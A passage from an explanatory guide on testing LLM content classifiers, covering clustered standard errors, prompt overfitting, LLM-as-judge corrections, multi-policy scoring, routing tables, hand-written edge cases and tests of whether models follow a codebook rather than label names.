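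Members of a group usually behave somewhat alike but not identically. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of cases in the same group. The term is positive when both cases score above the average or both score below it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. You therefore can't tell from the number of copies alone how much precision a test has lost. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered formula also gave unreliable intervals on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

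Deleting exact copies helps, but it leaves the messages from the 300 customers who described the same melting cable in their own words. The company can group messages by product and fault, then report the number of groups next to the number of messages.

Something like this may have happened in the *PolicyGuard* study. Before the main test, Park and colleagues set aside 217 prompts that the policy's author never saw. The classifier got all 217 right, which the paper describes as strong evidence against overfitting. By the rule of three, its error rate should have been below about 1.4%. It made 30 errors on the 927 prompts of the main test, or 3.2%. A classifier with that error rate would get 217 independent prompts all right less than once in a thousand tries. The likely explanation is that the prompts weren't independent. They came from templates, and prompts from the same template differed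 only in names or values. The 217 may have included few of the difficult templates.

This also affects the study's main claim about false alarms. The target, set in advance, was for the upper end of the Wilson interval to stay below 5%, and it came out at 4.8%. But the ordinary Wilson interval doesn't account for the templates, and one that did would probably be wider, so its upper end might have been above 5%.

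Running the classifier five times on each message doesn't create new cases either. It reduces only the uncertainty that comes from flips between runs, which is small if the classifier rarely flips. The company should average the five results for each message and still use 300 as the sample size.

### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose someone writes twenty prompts, all with a true recall of 95%, and tries each on the same 300 URGENT cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 97% on average, by luck, and the company will adopt it as an improvement. With only 50 URGENT cases, each prompt has an 8% chance (0.95^50) of a perfect score, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of the twenty gets one.

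In practice, similar prompts fail on many of the same messages, so the inflation is smaller. But people also adjust a prompt to the errors they've just seen. They add a sentence about humidifiers because the classifier missed one message about a humidifier, and the score goes up by one case whether or not the sentence ever helps again. This is overfitting to the archive, and it can happen even when nobody has trained the model on it.

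The company can avoid the problem by using the improvement cases to choose among the twenty, then running only the winner on the final test, once. Park and colleagues did this carefully. They revised their policy in three sessions using 435 validation prompts, then froze the policy and the analysis code, recorded a digital fingerprint of the policy, and ran the final tests in a single session. Their revisions added only about ten lines and took about 15 minutes, so they had little opportunity to overfit.

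Researchers who have used test results to choose a prompt should say so. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares two versions of a policy classifier on 12,000 records of what AI agents did, and describes the results as after-the-fact diagnostics because test feedback had influenced the choice of prompts. The later version made 597 false alarms instead of 619 and missed the same number of violations, 505. A gain of 22 cases in 12,000 is so small that choosing prompts using test feedback could plausibly explain it. The researchers also checked a subset of 4,640 records whose correct label was clear from the record itself, and the improvement remained after they removed 426 duplicates. Removing duplicates prevents repeated records from inflating the gain, but only new records could show that the gain didn't come from the choice of prompt.

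### When an LLM marks the test

The number of human labels limits the size of all these tests, so companies often have a second LLM, called a judge, mark the classifier's decisions as right or wrong. A judge can check a month's 20,000 decisions overnight, which nearly eliminates sampling error but introduces the judge's own mistakes.

Suppose the judge approves 95% of the decisions that are right (*q*₁) and rejects 80% of those that are wrong (*q*₀). If θ is the classifier's true accuracy, the approved decisions are of two kinds: right ones that the judge approves, and wrong ones that it lets through. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share *p* that it approves is therefore

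*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If the judge approves 93.5% of the mailbox decisions, the corrected accuracy is (0.935 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 98%, which matches the classifier's true accuracy in the running example. The raw score was too low because the classifier made far more right decisions, which the judge could wrongly reject, than wrong ones, which it could wrongly approve. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw score switches from too high to too low when true accuracy rises above (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁). That threshold is 80% for this judge, so the raw score would be too high for a classifier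 with an accuracy of 60%.

The company has to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from decisions that people have also checked, and the interval around the corrected score must include the uncertainty in those estimates. If people check 200 right and 200 wrong decisions, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an accuracy of 98% plus or minus about 4 points, cut off at 100%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 right decisions, so having the judge mark another 20,000 wouldn't help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten human labels of each kind, then using the results to decide which kind to collect more of.

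Without the judge, people could have checked 400 randomly chosen decisions and estimated the accuracy to within about 1.4 points. Using the judge made the estimate worse. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a judge only if the squared correlation between its marks and people's is at least 0.4. At that level, adding the judge makes the estimate about as precise as having 1.5 times as many human labels. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. In the mailbox example the figure is 0.18, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time, because it wrongly rejects about 980 of the month's decisions while the classifier makes only about 400 errors.

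For a rare class, the correction can give an impossible result if the assumed false-alarm rate is slightly wrong. The classifier flags 2.93% of the mail as urgent. With a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the same formula gives the correct share of urgent messages, 1%. If the company mistakenly believes that the false-alarm rate is 3%, the formula gives −0.08%. Such mistakes are easy to make when the rate is estimated from a small sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the researchers applied the correction to GPT-5.4's decisions about whether the items in 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. They estimated its error rates from 164 pairs. It had correctly rejected 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals,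 but they also had to assume that the error rates were the same for all the pairs.

That assumption can fail badly when a company uses one judge to compare two classifiers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to examination questions and scored each judge by *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 with one model's answers and only 0.09 with the other's. Because the correction divides by *J*, a low *J* turns small mistakes in the error rates into large ones in the result. In one comparison that applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other's, the corrected estimate put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A company that changes its prompt should therefore recheck its judge on the new prompt's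 decisions.

Fiedler found that prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo also uses, held up better. People label a random sample of the items that the judge has marked. The method starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by some fraction of the difference between the judge's average on all items and its average on the sample. If the judge is useless, the best fraction is close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. With very few human labels, this method can also do worse than the labels alone. The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. For two-class labels, Arawjo found that a higher kappa reduced the risk of false findings from raw judge scores but didn't remove it.

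### Right under every policy at once

Many systems check each item against several criteria. A marketplace might check every listing against rules on weapons, medicines, counterfeits and seven other subjects. If a classifier is right 93% of the time on each of the ten criteria and its errors are independent, it is right on all ten for about 48% of listings (0.93^10). The figure would be 93% if all the errors fell on the same listings, and 30% if no listing had more than one error.

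OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses this strict scoring. The two models are versions of OpenAI's open models, trained to label content under a policy in the prompt. In an internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller 43.6%, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2% and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores are not comparable with the F1 of 82.9% that both safeguard models reached on an older moderation dataset, because F1 measures something different. OpenAI does not state how many policies each item had. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each policy with five policies, and about 93% with ten.

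Newer results show how much a score depends on the policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first has about 16 separate rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29, and the third expresses a similar structure in an invented vocabulary. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

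| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A score of 54.0% on 16 separate rules corresponds to about 96% per rule if errors are independent. Exceptions lowered the specialised model's score most, but it rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy. This method requires many more calls to the model, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score on the separate rules. The scores also exclude conversations that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. Counting refusals as errors would lower GPT-5.5's average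 over the three kinds of policy from 34.9% to about 32%. Wrong labels also distort this kind of score more, because a single wrong label among 16 makes a correct answer count as wrong.

The gap between strict and simple scoring depends on the test set. In *AdaGuard* (2026), for 76.1% of items in one dataset, GPT-5.2 judged correctly whether the item broke any rule, but it named exactly the right rules for 52.7%. On a second dataset the figures were nearly equal, at 83.1% and 82.9%, probably because few items there broke more than one rule.

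gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has therefore scored 97% in the *PolicyGuard* test, 44% in OpenAI's and 2% on Zhang and colleagues' policies with exceptions. A company should choose the scoring that matches its action. If any violation removes the listing, naming four of the five broken rules is good enough. If the seller receives a list of things to fix, it isn't.

### Reading a routing table

A routing agent gives one answer per message but has several ways of being wrong. Suppose the appliance company replaces its two labels with four destinations and tests the agent on a month of mail:

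| True destination | Sent to Safety | Sent to Repairs | Sent to Refunds | Sent to General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 190 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Repairs | 330 | 5,400 | 120 | 150 | 6,000 |
| Refunds | 20 | 200 | 4,700 | 80 | 5,000 |
| General | 46 | 300 | 250 | 8,204 | 8,800 |
| Total | 586 | 5,908 | 5,071 | 8,435 | 20,000 |

The diagonal cells count the correct decisions, which total 18,494, an accuracy of 92.5%. Each row shows where one kind of message went, so dividing its diagonal cell by the row total gives recall, which is 95% for Safety and 90% for Repairs. Each column shows what one team receives, so dividing its diagonal cell by the column total gives precision. Of the messages the refunds team receives, 93% belong there, but two in three of those sent to the safety officer should have gone elsewhere.

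The individual cells are more useful than the totals. Most of the safety officer's false alarms, 330 of 396, are repair requests, and eight of the ten missed injuries went to Repairs. Both errors probably come from messages like the one about the melted cable, where a customer reports a burn and also wants the heater mended. The criteria need a sentence that says where to send such messages. Where a missed injury is sent also matters, because a technician who opens a repair request the same day may notice the burned hand and pass the message on, but a message in the General queue can wait a week.

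A single average can hide all this. Accuracy depends mostly on the largest rows. Macro-F1, the plain average of the four F1 scores, weights every destination equally and comes to 0.82 here because the F1 for Safety is only 0.48. Neither number distinguishes an injury sent to Refunds from a refund sent to General, so a company that wants one figure should set a penalty for each error in a given cell and add up the penalties.

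If the archive contains 500 messages for each destination instead of a month's real mail, the percentages within each row are still valid, but the columns are wrong until someone reweights the rows to match real mail volumes. Rates based on small counts are also uncertain. If none of 300 Safety messages went to Refunds in a test, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean two misrouted injury reports a month. The table should have an extra column for messages that the agent refused, referred to a person or answered unreadably, because leaving them out makes every other column look better.

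## What do hand-written edge cases add, and how are they written?

An archive contains only messages customers have already sent. Suppose that two or three times a year, a customer whose old case is closed reports a new injury from the replacement product. That is about one URGENT message in a thousand, so a final test with 300 URGENT messages has a 74% chance of containing none. Some clauses in the criteria may never have decided a past message's label. If the company starts selling a battery-powered vacuum cleaner next month, no archived message describes its battery catching fire. To test the classifier on such messages, someone has to write them. An edge case is a message that someone writes or picks because it lies near a boundary in the criteria.

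Invented messages can also expose weaknesses on subjects that the archive does cover. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained on film reviews to recognise praise and criticism. On archived sentences containing a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. The researchers then wrote simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and BERT got 84.8% of them wrong. RoBERTa got only 7.2% of these wrong, but it failed on 30.2% of the sentences with a neutral phrase between the negation and the praise. Archived reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often ignore the word "not" and still be right. These failure rates don't apply to current LLMs, which are far more capable, but a good archive score could hide the same kind of weakness in any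 model.

### From clauses to pairs of messages

The author of the test first splits the criteria into clauses, each of which turns on one fact. In the mailbox, a message is URGENT if

- it reports an injury or a fire,
- the harm has happened,
- the writer connects it with the product, and
- it is not part of a closed case.

Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, and only the one with four yeses is URGENT. For each clause, the author writes one message with four yeses and another where only that clause's answer is no. The two messages form a minimal pair and should share as many words as possible. A message about a feared fire in a closed case is less useful because it is ROUTINE for two reasons, and the classifier can overlook either one and still be right.

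Political event coding has many cases where similar reports need different labels. A paper by He and colleagues gives three versions of a report about a hunger strike by Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist, against abuses by the security forces. The label is THREATEN if Sidhoum announces the strike, PROTEST if he stages it, and YIELD if he ends it after negotiations. Only the PROTEST version comes from a news report, and the researchers wrote the other two. All three mention the same man, the same security forces and a hunger strike, so a classifier that relied on those words would give them all the same label.

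A test whose only labels are conflict and cooperation could miss this mistake, because announcing the strike and staging it both count as conflict. He and colleagues also compared prompts that contained only label names with prompts that added a detailed codebook, including rules and examples for such distinctions. Averaged over four small models, the codebook raised macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633 on 15 detailed labels, but only from 0.893 to 0.914 on the two coarse ones. A test should therefore use the labels that trigger the company's actions.

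Six pairs for the mailbox might look like this:

| What the pair tests | Expected label: URGENT | Expected label: ROUTINE |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or fire | The toaster burned my hand. | The toaster burned my bread. |
| The harm has happened | The kettle's handle broke and I scalded my foot. | The kettle's handle broke and I could have scalded my foot. |
| Connection with the product | I cut my thumb on your blender while making soup. | I cut my thumb on a knife while making soup in your blender. |
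| Closed case | The iron burned my arm. My case is still open. | The iron burned my arm. My case is now closed. |
| Closed case and new injury | My case about the iron is closed. The replacement burned me today. | My case about the iron is closed. The replacement reached me today. |
| Negation | I thought nobody was hurt when the fan broke, but my son was. | I thought my son was hurt when the fan broke, but he wasn't. |

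Two clauses seem to conflict in the message about the replacement iron, because it involves both a closed case and an injury. The new burn isn't part of the old case, so the message is URGENT. If the author can't resolve such a conflict from the criteria, the criteria need another sentence.

Second-hand reports need pairs too. "My neighbour told me your heater set fire to her curtains" is URGENT, since the criteria don't require the writer to have seen the fire. "Your manual told me the heater could set fire to my curtains" only repeats a warning, so it is ROUTINE. Other cases combine several topics. A customer may ask for a refund, complain about the delivery and mention a burned hand. The author can write one version with the burn at the beginning and another with it at the end, and both should be URGENT.

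Anthropic's *Create strong empirical evaluations*, a guide for developers, lists missing, irrelevant and overly long input among the edge cases to test. To test long input, a test writer could put the sentence about the burned hand in the middle of a 3,000-word correspondence. This case should go through the whole decision pipeline, because the code that splits long messages may cause the error. An empty message reports no injury, so it is ROUTINE under the criteria. But the customer may have attached a photograph of a burn and written nothing, so the company might prefer to have a person look at it.

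People who work with the subject every day can suggest cases that the test writer wouldn't think of. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate before writing 29 types of test for hate-speech detectors. Several of them complained that detectors flag people who quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it, and such quotations became one of the 29 types. For the mailbox, the people to ask are the safety officer and the repair technicians.

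Edge cases need to be adapted as well as translated for use in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) rebuilt these tests in ten languages. It left out the tests for slurs that also have an innocent meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent, and adapted the tests of unusual spelling to Arabic and Mandarin. The toaster pair works in English because "burned" fits both a hand and bread. In a language with a different verb for each, the classifier could tell the messages apart by the verb, so the author would need another pair.

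### The three test types of CheckList

Users of CheckList, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, draw up a table with a row for each ability the task requires, such as understanding negation, the order of events or who did what to whom. They then try to write three types of test for each row, all inspired by software testing.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known labels, like the pairs above. A template can generate many of them. For example, "The [product] burned my [body part]" with ten products and five body parts gives 50 messages. These would show whether the classifier recognises a burned hand but not a burned knee. But if it gives all 50 the same label, they amount to one piece of evidence.

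An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as replacing one city with another, introducing a typo or adding a request for a refund. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed the place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment analysis tool changed its prediction noticeably in 20.8% of cases.

A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the decision in a known direction. Adding "It also burned my hand this morning" to a complaint about a toaster should change the label from ROUTINE to URGENT, never the reverse. When the researchers added insults such as "You are lame" to the airline tweets, Google's tool rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive than before.

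Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled messages, because they compare the classifier's decisions before and after a change to the message. The company can run them on a whole month of mail. But a program that labels everything ROUTINE passes every invariance test, so the company also needs cases with known labels.

The list of abilities seems to help more than the templates. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Those who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is weak evidence that templates help. A Microsoft team tried CheckList for about five hours on a product that they had already tested extensively, and found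 many faults they hadn't known about.

### Editing real messages

The messages in the table above are short and tidy, but customers' messages often aren't. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from items in an existing test set. An expert makes small changes to an item that usually alter its correct label, and the original and its altered versions form a contrast set. For the mailbox, an expert could take a rambling 200-word complaint and change "burned my hand" to "nearly burned my hand". The classifier would still have to find those words among everything else the customer wrote.

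Gardner and colleagues count a set as passed only if the model gets every item in it right. On pairs like those in the table, a program that always answers ROUTINE gets half of the messages right but passes none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of them. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, one person could write about 1,000 good items in a week.

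"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that the people who designed the task write the contrast sets, without looking at any model's answers. Otherwise they would tend to write cases around one model's particular mistakes, and the set would be less useful for testing the next model. Contrast sets therefore differ from messages that hostile senders write to mislead a particular classifier.

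### Cases written by an LLM

More recent tools have an LLM write the cases. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts rules about the output from a prompt, writes the opposite of each rule and generates test inputs from both. For a prompt that asks for a word's part of speech, the tool chose "play", which can be a noun or a verb, to provoke an answer that breaks a rule. On all four models tested, inputs generated from the opposites led to more violations than inputs generated from the rules.

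The tool also finds gaps in a prompt. On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. The exception was a prompt for sorting news articles, which didn't say what to do with an article that fits several categories, so the LLM invented rules to fill the gap. A company can use such invented rules to see which decisions it has yet to make.

PromptPex doesn't supply the correct answer to each test. Sharma and colleagues leave that to the user. An LLM checks whether the output follows the prompt, but it doesn't see the input. If the prompt requires either URGENT or ROUTINE, a program that always answers ROUTINE would pass.

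Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, generate tests from published rulebooks, including financial regulations and AI companies' rules for their own models. Their suite has four probes for each of 397 rules: a direct request, a scenario, a boundary case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. The probes test a chatbot's replies rather than a classifier's labels, but they show why one case per rule isn't enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 59.2% of the rules under all four probes, and the older GPT-4o followed 28.0%. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's compliance score was 0.21 lower under pressure than with direct requests, while Haiku's didn't fall.

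Extracting the rules also introduced errors. An expert judged 53 of 56 extracted rules faithful to the original text, but said some of these had lost an exception. Rhodes and Singer point out that lost exceptions make models look worse than they are. In the mailbox, if the LLM extracting the rules dropped the clause about closed cases, the expected label for every burn would be URGENT, and the test would count correct ROUTINE labels as mistakes.

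LLMs are good at finding inputs on which a model fails. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tested this with prompts for moderating a student forum and restaurant reviews. When they asked an LLM for typical inputs, the tested model got 3.1% of them wrong. When they asked for inputs that would make the model fail, it got 49.7% wrong. Their own system asks for inputs on which the current prompt is likely to be ambiguous, and the model got 63.5% of those wrong. The fixed if-then rules of four imaginary moderators determined which answers were wrong. Lee and Kahng didn't use an LLM to judge the answers because LLMs did so much of the rest of the work that the test could have become circular.

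That risk is greatest when the LLM that writes the cases is also the classifier. Suppose it associates "injury" with burns, cuts and electric shocks. It could write 500 messages about these and label them all correctly without ever producing one about a man whose cough began when he bought the humidifier. Any wrong labels could also go unnoticed, as they can when an LLM labels the archive. None of these studies measures how often a writer and a classifier share a blind spot, but it is plausible that they do, because most models often chose the same wrong answer in the cybersecurity tests described earlier.

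Anthropic's guide advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand. That is reasonable for ordinary inputs, where occasional bad questions have little effect on the average. Near a boundary, the correct label is harder to decide, and 100 test cases based on the same misunderstanding are worse than none. The company can let an LLM from another provider propose messages, but people should decide the labels without seeing the LLM's suggested labels. They should also write messages for anything it left out. When a case fails, Lee and Kahng's system generates three similar ones for a person to label, which helps to show whether the failure is general or specific to that message.

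### Reporting the results by clause

Suppose the classifier is right on nine of the twelve messages in the table, a pass rate of 75%. If the author then adds ten easy messages about burned hands and the classifier gets them all right, the pass rate rises to 86% even though the classifier hasn't changed. Pass rates depend on which cases the author chose to write. Lee and Kahng's model, for example, could have an error rate of 3% or 64% depending on the request used to produce the inputs. The company needs a random sample of real mail to estimate accuracy in use.

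Two classifiers with similar overall pass rates can also have opposite faults. Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial hate-speech detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja. Perspective was right on 98.6% of sentences that expressed explicit hatred of a group, but on only 3.8% of harmless sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". SiftNinja was right on 7.9% of the hateful sentences and 96.2% of the harmless ones, because it flagged very little. The two figures average 51% for Perspective and 52% for SiftNinja, so the detectors look equally good. But a moderator using Perspective would have to restore harmless posts it had flagged, while one using SiftNinja would have to look for hateful posts it had missed.

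The company should report how many pairs the classifier passed for each clause. If it passes all ten pairs about negation but only four of ten about closed cases, the author knows which sentence of the criteria to look at first. Each case should run several times, since decisions near a boundary are most likely to change between runs. An injury case that passes only three of five runs should count as a failure.

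Ten passes out of ten prove little because the test is small, and hand-written pairs may all miss the same difficulty. Gardner and colleagues therefore warn that contrast sets can reveal that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is correct.

Passing a set of edge cases is weaker evidence when those cases have guided the repairs. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that models trained on deliberately difficult examples did better on HateCheck than the four models in the original study. But some of the people who wrote those examples received hints based on weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, so the test wasn't fully independent. If the company rewrites the clause about closed cases because six pairs failed, those pairs become improvement cases, though they can still serve as permanent tests after later changes.

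The archive also helps the company decide which failures to fix first, because it shows how often each clause matters. If the classifier fails whenever a customer with a closed case reports a new injury, it misses two or three injuries a year. If it flags every message that contains "could have", the safety officer may get hundreds of extra false alarms a month.

### When experts disagree about the answer

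Some edge cases have no agreed label. For HateCheck, five trained annotators labelled each of 3,901 cases. In 22 cases, fewer than four agreed with the label the researchers had intended. Röttger and colleagues removed these and all other cases made from the same templates, 173 in total. They had already left out humour, because the people they interviewed and the earlier research disagreed about when a joke is hateful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) follows a similar rule. It pairs each text with one clause that the text violates and one that it doesn't, leaving out any clause that only a minority of annotators thought the text violated.

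Removing disputed cases makes a test fairer to the classifier, but it also removes cases that show where the criteria are incomplete. Anthropic recommends including cases on which even people would find it hard to agree. Lee and Kahng's results suggest that there are many of them. They used four imaginary moderators with different policies. One rejected all profanity, while another tolerated slang and a harsh tone. Of the difficult inputs their system generated, 91.7% produced an answer that at least one moderator considered wrong. They take this as a sign that the inputs lie where reasonable policies differ. Many apparent model failures may therefore come from questions the prompt writer hasn't answered.

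The company should keep disputed cases out of the pass rate and ask why the experts disagree. If the criteria leave a gap, as they do for the infected burn from a closed case, the head of the safety department can fill it and label the case. The experts may disagree about "My hand has been red since I bought the iron" because nobody can tell from the message whether the iron caused the redness, and a new rule won't supply that fact. If the system can refer messages to a person, referral should be the expected answer. If it can only choose between two labels, the test should accept either, unless the company decides that any possible injury is URGENT.

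## Does a correct decision show that the criteria were applied?

A customer writes to the safety mailbox, "The heater you sold my mother has stopped working. She's 91 and it's minus five outside." Under the company's criteria this message is ROUTINE, because it reports no injury and no fire. Most people would still call it urgent, and an LLM learned the word from text written by people. If the classifier answers URGENT, the label's name probably influenced the decision more than the criteria did. When the message is about a burned hand, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the classifier followed, because both lead to URGENT.

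A classifier can also reach the right label without applying the criteria, by copying the label of the most similar past decision in its prompt. For most mail, the criteria, the label names and the past decisions all point to the same label, so high accuracy doesn't show which of them the classifier relies on. To find out, researchers keep the texts the same, change the criteria to conflict with the label names or the past decisions, and check which the classifier follows.

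### Seven tests of a codebook

Halterman and Keith devised seven such tests, which they published as a preprint in 2024 and later in the journal *Political Analysis*.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a passing model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid labels | Ask for labels as usual | Returns only labels from the codebook |
| 2. Definitions | Ask for the label of a definition copied from the codebook | Returns the label that belongs to it |
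| 3. Examples | Do the same with the codebook's own examples | Returns the label printed with each example |
| 4. Order | Reverse or shuffle the entries | Gives every text the same label as before |
| 5. Exclusion | Add an arbitrary exception to the codebook, its trigger to the text, or both | Rejects the class only when both are present |
| 6. Generic labels | Replace the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Picks the label attached to the right definition |
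| 7. Swapped labels | Attach each name to another class's definition | Picks the label attached to the right definition |

The first four tests need no labelled archive, so a company can run them before it pays anyone to annotate. Halterman and Keith tried them with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using reports of political violence in Pakistan that fall into 12 classes. Three models did well on the first three tests, and the fourth model did so badly that the researchers dropped it. But tests 2 and 3 only require the model to find a passage it has just received. All four models changed some of their labels when the order of the entries changed.

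The exclusion test checks whether a model applies a rule that it can't have learned in training. The researchers added a note to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the report. They tested all four combinations of the original and changed texts. The model should reject the category only when both texts are changed, and it passes only if it is right in all four cases. A model that ignores the new rule gets three right, and one that rejects the category whenever either text mentions elephants gets two, so an average over the four would overstate how well both apply the rule.

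Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two models that went on to this stage, did poorly. Part of the failure may be ordinary inaccuracy, because a model that mislabels the unchanged report has already failed. Their weighted F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores, weighted by class size) was only 0.53 and 0.57 with the unchanged codebook. A company that uses this test should therefore report results separately for messages the classifier labelled correctly at first.

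Both models also did worse with generic labels and with swapped ones. Generic labels remove the help of a familiar name, while swapped labels make the name misleading. A model that relied only on the definitions would score the same in both tests as with the original names.

Two other results from the same work suggest that Mistral-7B relied on the label names. When the researchers removed parts of the codebook one after another, its score rose at the step that took out the definitions and left only the names. In a sample of answers they read, the model labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare and offered education as an alternative, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education. It labelled another text RALLY when the first sentence contained the word "rally" but the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

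### Where the decisions go

A low score with swapped labels doesn't show whether the model used the labels' original meanings or made other errors. The audit by Mishra and colleagues distinguishes these by rearranging the definitions so that every label gets another class's definition. If the definition of a riot is now attached to ASSASSINATION, then for a report of a riot, the answer ASSASSINATION matches the supplied definitions, RIOT matches the original labelling, and any other valid label matches neither.

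The researchers used ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. Mistral-7B's answers fell out as follows:

| | Followed the new definitions | Kept the original label | Another label | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party platforms (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

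Random guessing would match the new definitions in 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of cases, so Mistral-7B was hardly better than chance. Perfect adherence to the definitions wouldn't have given 100% either, because the model also makes mistakes with the unaltered codebook, where its weighted F1 on the three datasets was about 0.64, 0.55 and 0.42. On the Pakistani reports, the most common result was an answer that matched neither version, so the rearrangement seems to have confused the model more than it revealed a strong reliance on the label names.

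A smaller check included Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times as large. With one rearrangement and 200 documents per dataset, it followed the new definitions in 24.5% of cases on both the protests and the Pakistani reports, and kept the original label in 57.0% of cases on the protests and 45.0% on the Pakistani reports. On the party platforms it kept the original label in 49.5% of cases and never followed the new definition. Greater size helped on two of the datasets, but on all three the model still kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition. Results in the main audit varied a good deal between rearrangements, so a check with only one is rough.

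Fine-tuning is the usual remedy when a model scores poorly. Halterman and Keith recommend it, and it raised their Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. But in the audit, fine-tuning strengthened the original labelling without reliably increasing adherence. On the protest reports, adherence fell for both fine-tuned models, although the ordinary scores improved for both models on all three datasets. A team that looked only at F1 would not have noticed that the classifier had become harder to redirect with a new codebook.

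### Examples that carry an old policy

Many systems search the archive for the items most similar to the new one and put them in the prompt with their labels. Adding 20 such examples to the codebook raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.55 to 0.77. But a program that took the most common label among the same 20 examples, without using an LLM, scored 0.76. The labels alone were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement.

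Mishra and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves, and the human label was "market regulation". The prompt contained the definition of that class and eight similar sentences with their labels. Mistral-7B answered "economic growth", the label of the most similar sentence. The example with the correct label was fourth.

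The researchers then exchanged the labels of two classes in each codebook, such as assassination and terrorism, and scored the answers against the new arrangement. The examples in the prompt had either their old labels or labels that matched the new codebook. These are the weighted F1 scores of Llama-3.3-70B:

| | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New codebook, no examples | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
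| New codebook, examples with old labels | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| New codebook, examples with new labels | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the first two datasets, giving examples with the old labels led to lower scores than giving no examples. Those examples did not lower the score on the party platforms, where the two swapped classes made up only about 18% of the sentences and the examples could help with the rest. Relabelling the same examples raised the score on all three datasets.

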